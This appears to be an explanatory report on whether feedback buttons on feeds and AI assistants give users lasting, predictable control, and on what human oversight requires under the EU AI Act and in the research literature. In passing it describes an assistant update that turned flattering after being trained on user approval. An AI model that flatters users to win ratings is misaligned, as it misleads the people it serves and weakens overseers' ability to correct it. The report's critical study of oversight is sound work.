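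The model bill would require platforms to exempt a group of users from changes to their recommenders for at least 12 months. This test could show whether a redesigned feed serves people better over time, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of a button unless only the button had changed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that most platforms don't keep such groups for longer than three months, and that small platforms may not have enough users to set aside.

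A regulator would also have to decide what should happen when people go back to watching a topic they had rejected. In the TikTok experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, 5 of the 15 accounts that had pressed "Not interested" relapsed after they started watching the topic again. Those five runs are failures if "lasting" means that a press should outweigh later viewing, but they aren't evidence about compliance if it means only that the effect shouldn't fade by itself. The guidelines' preference for explicit signals suggests the stricter reading, but a child who has changed their mind would then need an easy way to withdraw the request. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has asked the Commission for technical guidance on metrics and methods, which could usefully begin by defining "lasting".

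### Objections from platforms and free-speech lawyers

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued to stop Minnesota's disclosure law the day before it took effect in July 2025. It argues that the law compels companies to speak, interferes with their editorial choices, takes their trade secrets and uses terms too vague to follow (NetChoice, 2025). In the Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025), NetChoice's Paul Taske added that published algorithms could help bad actors, and that the state was using disclosure to pressure companies over how they rank posts. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, replied that companies had been testing addictive algorithms on residents "effectively in secret". The judge had not ruled by late April 2026.

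The trade-secret complaint is stronger against some explanations than others. Minnesota requires an explanation of how preferences are weighed against every other signal, which reveals something about the ranking formula. A notice of a button's usual effect would reveal much less. The vagueness complaint is harder to answer. Jane Kirtley, a professor of media law, told the Star Tribune that such challenges have succeeded before, because people who can't tell what a law forbids may censor themselves. The model bill's phrase "all reasonable steps" would probably face the same challenge.

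Requiring platforms to act on feedback raises a different free-speech question, because it affects which posts they show. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), five justices of the US Supreme Court suggested that choosing and ordering posts is a form of expression. Diab, a law professor, concedes that a law requiring user control might restrict that expression. He thinks the restriction could be justified, because the platform could still offer its own selection and the law would protect users' autonomy. His argument is strongest for a law that lets users choose between feeds, whereas the model bill would regulate the output of every feed, though only by requiring it to follow what each user had asked for.

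Lower courts have reached different results on laws about feeds. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against designs and algorithms that companies know can be harmful, finding that it restricted too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025). In August 2026 another judge denied requests from TikTok, Meta and YouTube to suspend parts of a Californian law on addictive feeds for children (Davila, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Neither law makes platforms follow users' stated preferences, so the cases are only a rough guide to how courts would treat the model bill.

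*NY's Digital Bills Could Make Things Worse For Teens*, from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, raises a practical objection to banning personalised feeds, which is that New York's restrictions could make it harder to keep posts about self-harm and eating disorders away from teenagers. The group has a commercial interest in saying so, but it has a point about feedback, because a platform can't act on what a user rejected last week if it isn't allowed to keep a record of it.

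### Enforcement so far

A Dutch ruling against Meta is the closest that any court has come to enforcing lasting feedback. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that the court ordered Meta to make its feeds without profiling easy to reach, and to keep them in place once people chose them. The court called Meta's practice of switching people back a "dark pattern", meaning a design that steers people away from what they want. The setting was either on or off, so the court didn't have to measure anything. A court would have had more difficulty judging the case of a Facebook user with health anxiety who, according to a 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, asked for "less of this" more than 100 times and kept getting distressing medical posts.

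The Commission has concentrated on the design of feeds. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over features such as infinite scroll, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". In July the Commission issued a similar finding against Meta (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

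In November 2026, the Commission made another preliminary finding against TikTok, that it had failed to assess and reduce the risk of "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows people more harmful videos as they interact with them. This finding is closer to the subject of feedback because it concerns what the recommender learns from implicit feedback. The Commission could treat a weak "Not interested" button as evidence that TikTok hadn't reduced the risk, but it would be enforcing a duty to manage risk, not a duty to make the button work. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, wants the case to lead to binding design rules.

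In Britain, Ofcom complained in May 2026 that TikTok and YouTube had "failed to commit to any significant changes" to reduce harmful content in children's feeds, in a statement quoted by DESIblitz. Both companies defended their existing protections.

### What covers assistants?

Almost none of these laws and codes apply to the thumbs buttons in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, whereas a conversation with an assistant is normally private. Ofcom's E3 covers systems that rank posts from many users, and Minnesota's 2026 act covers sites where people communicate with one another. The model bill defines a recommender more broadly and lists prompts among the data that people provide, so it might cover an assistant that picks products or search results for someone. Its definition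 fits answers that the assistant writes itself much less well.

The Commission's guidelines say platforms should assess the risks of built-in chatbots, such as Meta's assistant on Instagram, before offering them to children, make them easy to turn off, and warn that they can be wrong. Feedback tools anywhere on the platform should be easy for children to find and use. But the guidelines call for feedback to have a lasting impact only on recommendations, so a child who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down has no assurance that it will change anything.

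European data protection law gives people rights over personal data, including the notes in an assistant's memory, but it doesn't specify how a rating should change a shared model. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and its human oversight provisions are mainly for the staff who supervise high-risk systems.

Lawmakers could sensibly extend the Commission's wording, "swift, direct and lasting impact", to corrections people make to their own memory page in an assistant. It would be a bad rule for ratings that train a shared model, because one person's thumbs-up on a flattering answer would then have a lasting effect on what strangers hear. A duty to explain suits those ratings better. Before someone rates an answer, the company can say that it will send the whole conversation, that it may use the conversation to train a model for everyone,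 and that the person shouldn't expect the answers they get to change.

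## Whether unpredictable feedback weakens human oversight

Many laws and policies on AI rely on people to notice when a system goes wrong and to correct it. If giving feedback is one way of doing that, people who can't tell what their feedback will change may be poor overseers. The argument has four steps:

1. Overseeing a system requires the power to change what it does.
2. Using that power well requires foreseeing what an intervention will do.
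3. Much of the feedback people give has effects they can't foresee.
4. So giving such feedback isn't meaningful oversight.

The third step is well supported for ratings that train a shared model but much less so for controls such as muting a word. The rest of the argument depends on what oversight requires.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person overseeing a system, such as someone supervising a factory robot that is about to hit a worker, is effective only if four conditions hold.

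- Causal power: the supervisor can make a relevant difference, for example because the stop button works.
- Epistemic access: the supervisor knows enough about the situation, including that the robot is about to hit someone and that the button will stop it.
- Self-control: the supervisor is alert and free enough to decide to press the button, and then does it.
- Fitting intentions: the supervisor wants to prevent the injury.

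Someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and is an effective overseer if they also want to reduce it.

The need for causal power supports the first step of the argument. Sterz and colleagues say that people can't oversee a system if they merely observe it or have only "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or actions that their workplace ignores. Mozilla's placebo button on YouTube was a pseudo-option. Lacking a real option may also change how people see their role. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash.

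The power can be indirect, though. Sterz and colleagues think the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may have enough power if they can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the company that supplies it. A thumbs-down could be part of oversight in the same way, if someone acts on it.

The second step is close to their account of epistemic access, which includes knowing "which effects will result from possible interventions". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same requirement. But overseers don't need perfect knowledge. The robot's supervisor needs to know that stopping is safer than carrying on, but not how the brakes work.

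People can also manage without much foresight if they can see what an intervention did and reverse it, as with ChatGPT's warmth setting. The second step is therefore too strong. A fairer version would require overseers either to foresee roughly what an intervention will do or to find out soon enough to correct it. A rating that trains a shared model doesn't meet even this weaker requirement, because the person who gave it never sees its separate effect and usually can't take it back.

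### Control as responsiveness to reasons

A different account of control came out of the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person can control a system without operating it directly, and that control has two necessary conditions.

They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts, so that if either were different, it would behave differently. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well in tests, but it was detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

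Thumbs ratings can weaken oversight because they don't record people's reasons. Suppose two people give a thumbs-down to the same medical answer, one because the dose is wrong and the other because the answer tells them to see a doctor, which they don't want to do. Acting on the first objection would make the answer safer, while acting on the second could make it less safe, but a model trained only on the thumbs receives the same signal from both. A written comment would give the reason, but it would help only if the company used it.

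The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it might have. That person must also understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even if everyone means well. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

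The person required by the tracing condition doesn't have to be the user. The reasons the system tracks may also belong to designers, lawmakers or others rather than its operator. On this account, an assistant could be under meaningful human control even if none of its users could predict what a thumbs-down would do.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It covers high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

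The overseer must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

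Sterz and colleagues find the list uneven because it includes a requirement as specific as a stop button and one as vague as understanding a system's limitations. They also note that it doesn't mention understanding the system's inputs.

The list has another gap. It covers interventions in what the system is doing now, but not whether overseers must know what their corrections will teach it. A court might include this knowledge under "capacities and limitations", but the article doesn't explicitly require it.

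Under Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), if a high-risk system continues to learn once it is in use, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, which the Act calls a feedback loop. For example, a tool might flag a certain kind of family as a risk to their children, which leads investigators to look harder at such families and record more problems. If the tool then learns from those records, it will give more weight to a pattern that it helped to create.

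So under the Act, the overseer is supposed to deal with individual outputs and the developer with what the system learns. An overseer's correction can fall under both responsibilities, because it can fix one decision and also become training data.

Neither duty applies yet. Both articles were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the part of the Act that contains them. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The unofficial reference page *Article 14* notes that the article's wording is unchanged.

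### A caseworker disagrees with a risk score

Some child-welfare agencies use predictive models to help decide which families to investigate for neglect or abuse. Suppose one of these models gives a family a high risk score, mainly because the agency has received several earlier reports about them. The caseworker knows that a neighbour who is in a dispute with the parents over a fence made every report, and that investigators found nothing wrong. She could respond in three ways.

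She could override the score and close the case. She doesn't know for certain that the child is safe, but she knows that no investigator will visit, and she can reopen the case if she learns something new.

If she can't override the score herself, she could appeal to a supervisor. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. She can't be sure the supervisor will agree, but she knows who will decide, can explain about the fence, and will find out the result. The parents might have a similar right to appeal an investigation.

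Or she could mark the score as wrong, so that the model learns from the mistake. This is much harder to predict, even with a very simple model. Suppose the model's records include 200 families with several earlier reports, and that 80 of them have the label "at risk". The model estimates the risk for any such family as the share with that label:

estimated risk = families labelled "at risk" ÷ all families in the group

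The estimate starts at 80 ÷ 200 = 40%, and the agency investigates if it is 25% or more. If the caseworker's correction removes one label, the estimate falls to 39.5% and no decision changes, even for the family she was worried about. If her colleagues make similar corrections, the first 30, including hers, lower the estimate to 25% and still change no decisions. The thirty-first lowers it to 24.5%, and the agency no longer investigates any family in the group, including those with reports from doctors and teachers.

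The caseworkers meant that some reports were unreliable, but the model had no way to record who had made a report, so it learned that earlier reports matter less. None of the caseworkers wanted that, and they couldn't have known whether their correction would be the first or the thirty-first. A real model would be more complicated, which would make the result even harder to foresee.

| Action | Effect on this family | Effect on other families | How the caseworker learns the result |
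|---|---|---|---|
| Override the score | Closes the case | None, unless the model learns from overrides | She sees it at once |
| Appeal to a supervisor | Depends on the supervisor | Usually none | The supervisor tells her |
| Mark the score as wrong | Possibly none | Anywhere from none to the end of all investigations in the group | She doesn't, unless the agency tells staff |

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on how people can challenge AI systems and reports proposals to use overrides and appeals as feedback for further training. Under these proposals, an override would have a foreseeable effect on the family in that case and an unforeseeable effect on others. A caseworker who knew this might hesitate to close a case she was sure about, because she wouldn't want to train the model to make mistakes in other cases.

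The agency could avoid this by keeping the two effects separate. An override would change only the decision, and the form would ask for the reason, such as "earlier reports came from one unreliable source". An analyst could collect these reasons, test a proposed update on last year's cases and see which decisions would have changed. In the example, the test would show investigations ending for the whole group, and the analyst could instead add information about who made each report. The caseworkers still wouldn't know in advance what the model would learn, but someone who could stop the update would.

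### What a challenge needs

An appeal gives people some control over a decision even if they can't predict the outcome. Research on contestability, affected people's ability to challenge a system's outputs, explains how.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions from companies, universities, public bodies and others to a public consultation on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, which included contestability as a core principle. Together, the submissions described a process in which people learn that a system has made a decision about them and that they can challenge it, receive an explanation, have a clear way to ask for a review, and then get a new decision or other outcome.

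Alfrink and colleagues add that a challenge requires more than a complaint. The reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, and must exchange arguments about the case with the person challenging it. If the challenge succeeds, that person should be able to get a new decision, a reversal or compensation.

A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer meets almost none of these requirements. The company receives it, but usually no identifiable person has the job of reconsidering the answer. The rating doesn't include a reason, although some products add a comment box. The user normally gets no reply. The rating may help change a future model, but that doesn't settle whether this user was right. Pressing "regenerate" produces a new answer without anyone considering what was wrong with the old one.

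For most answers, it doesn't matter if users can't predict what their feedback will do. The submissions that Lyons and colleagues studied supported challenges to decisions that significantly affect someone, and a dull recipe is unlikely to do that. Predictability matters more if a company treats a thumbs-down as an adequate way to report an answer that could injure someone.

Formal appeals can also fall short. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed a platform's moderation of their content. Many reported problems with the process, such as a lack of instructions or no response.

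People may also be able to predict a system's decisions without being able to contest them. Some researchers have proposed giving people a "flipset", a list of changes that would reverse a decision about them. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that £3,000 more in annual income would get them the loan. The applicant knows what that change would do but has no way to argue that the bank's rule is unfair or that its record of their income is wrong. An appeal would let them make either argument, though they would know less about what would happen.

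This further weakens the second step of the oversight argument. People don't always need to foresee what an intervention will do if someone competent has to consider it and respond. But people who give ordinary feedback usually can't foresee its effects and don't get a response.

Appeals are also limited because they mostly deal with one case at a time. Several submissions pointed out that an individual will struggle to challenge training data or the design of an algorithm, and may not be able to see discrimination at all. They suggested group legal actions and independent oversight. Alfrink and colleagues mention publishing appeals so that people can compare their treatment with that of others. If the caseworkers could see one another's reasons, they might notice that they were all complaining about unreliable reports, which none of them could tell from a single file.

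### Does understanding a system help people check it?

If overseers don't understand a system well enough to oversee it, an obvious remedy is to explain it to them. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this with a writing assistant in *From Use to Oversight* and found the opposite of what they expected.

Researchers gave 48 people up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with a writing assistant. Pressing Tab brought up to five suggestions for continuing the text, and a separate box let people give instructions, such as asking for a more positive tone. The researchers deliberately put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant produced its suggestions and how the text and instructions affected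 those suggestions.

People who saw the longer video understood the assistant better, but their finished letters contained more errors for their length, a moderate and statistically significant difference. They also accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of the letter. The two groups' letters were about equally good in relevance, flow and tone, and the groups felt about equally in control.

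Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people relied on it too much. People who understood how the assistant worked may instead have paid more attention to a suggestion's content than to its grammar. Most participants in both groups noticed that the assistant made mistakes, so those who watched the longer video didn't simply miss the problem.

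This result is uncertain for several reasons. The analysis of accepted errors was exploratory, and the researchers didn't correct it for multiple comparisons. Only 10 of the 24 people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 16 of the 24 in the other group. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but their tests would have missed a modest one in a sample this small. Their eight-person pilot had also found a difference in the opposite direction, with faulty suggestions making up 11% of those accepted by people who got the fuller explanation and 22% of those accepted by the others.

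The assistant also didn't learn from what people accepted or rejected. So the study tested whether understanding a system helps people catch its mistakes, and its results may not apply to people trying to predict what a correction will teach a model. People who had seen the explanation tended to write fuller instructions, which hints that it helped with steering, but the difference was due to a handful of cases.

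*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) also supports the general warning. It cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm more even when its advice was wrong. Which facts people learn therefore matters for oversight. Knowing that two in five suggestions contain a mistake may help a writer more than knowing how a language model works. Likewise, a caseworker may benefit more from knowing that the tool has no information about who made a report.

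### Are people who give feedback overseers at all?

The simplest reply to the oversight argument is that nobody appointed ordinary users as overseers. Someone who gives a recipe a thumbs-up wants help with dinner and hasn't agreed to reduce the risks of a language model, so it would be odd to call their thumbs-up a failure of oversight. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, this person may lack fitting intentions as well as knowledge. They may even have a conflicting interest, since a person who enjoys flattery has a reason to reward it.

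This is largely right, and it limits the argument to people whose job includes checking a system, such as the caseworker. But feedback from users with no official role can also change a system, as it did with GPT-4o. A company that trains and tests a model on users' ratings is using them as part of its quality control, so it should take into account how little they can see.

A second reply compares users with voters. People who vote for a party can't predict what it will do in office, and a single vote almost never decides an election, yet most people consider voting a meaningful form of control. The caseworkers are in much the same position as voters, since none of them knows whether theirs will be the thirty-first correction.

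Voting does show that people can share control over something without being able to foresee the effect of their own contribution. But voters know more than people who rate answers do. They know who the candidates are, and that a vote for one makes that candidate more likely to win. The counting rules are public, officials announce the result, and voters who regret their choice can reverse it at the next election. Someone who gives an encouraging answer a thumbs-up doesn't know whether the rating rewards warmth, accuracy or brevity, how much it counts, or whose preferences prevailed.

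The voter reply is therefore a better defence of unpredictable outcomes than of secret rules. If companies published what people collectively rewarded and how the next model changed, users could at least object to the overall result.

### Oversight by institutions

The strongest reply is that oversight of a shared model belongs with people who can see the combined effect of everyone's feedback, such as the company's staff, independent auditors or a regulator. They can compare versions, test for faults and stop an update, none of which a user can do by giving feedback. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account allows for this, since it requires only that the system respond to the relevant people's reasons and that someone suitable understands it and accepts responsibility.

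But institutions must meet those conditions in practice. OpenAI could have stopped the GPT-4o update in April 2025, but it took users' approval as evidence that the model was good. Users could reasonably have assumed that OpenAI had checked the model before releasing it. This resembles the weapons example, in which each group relies on the other to supply what it lacks.

Institutions can't always foresee the effects of feedback either, because developers have a limited ability to forecast what training data will teach a model. But an institution can release an update to a small group first, check for harm as well as approval, and restore the old version if necessary. That meets the weaker version of the second step, which allows overseers to discover an effect and correct it.

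Institutional oversight doesn't remove the need for feedback from individuals. An auditor who sees only averages may miss something obvious to a caseworker reading a single file. To contribute, the caseworker needs a way to give her reason and find out whether anyone acted on it, while the auditor needs the data and the authority to block an update.

### How oversight can excuse a bad system

Green's criticism applies even when overseers have a clear and predictable power to intervene. He examined 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that most research suggests people can't reliably provide that oversight. They often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and when they do override it, they tend to make the results worse.

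If Green is right, the caseworker's override is a weaker safeguard than it looked. She can predict that it will close the case, but caseworkers in general may close the wrong ones. Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic. They cite examples of people catching a system's errors, and think better design and training could help. Green accepts that some improvement is likely but doubts it will be enough.

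His second objection is that oversight can make a flawed system seem acceptable. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores from a program called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court required a written warning about the program's possible errors and biases. Green argues that discretion doesn't make a bad score better, so if the court didn't trust the scores, it should have kept them out of sentencing until they improved.

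Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who act on a system's output. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the officers who acted on its match.

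Feedback buttons could serve the same purpose. A company whose assistant gave dangerous advice might point out that users could have reported the advice, or that most had given it a thumbs-up. A rule requiring companies to explain their buttons could even strengthen this excuse, since the company could then say that users had known what their ratings would do.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

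The same test would suit feedback: an organisation that counts feedback as a safeguard could be asked to show that it finds faults and leads to repairs. The child-welfare agency could take old cases with known outcomes, give some of them deliberately wrong scores, and ask caseworkers to review the whole set. Rismani and colleagues planted mistakes in their suggestions in much the same way. The agency could then measure how many of the wrong scores the caseworkers caught, and whether a model updated with their corrections made better decisions on a separate set of cases.
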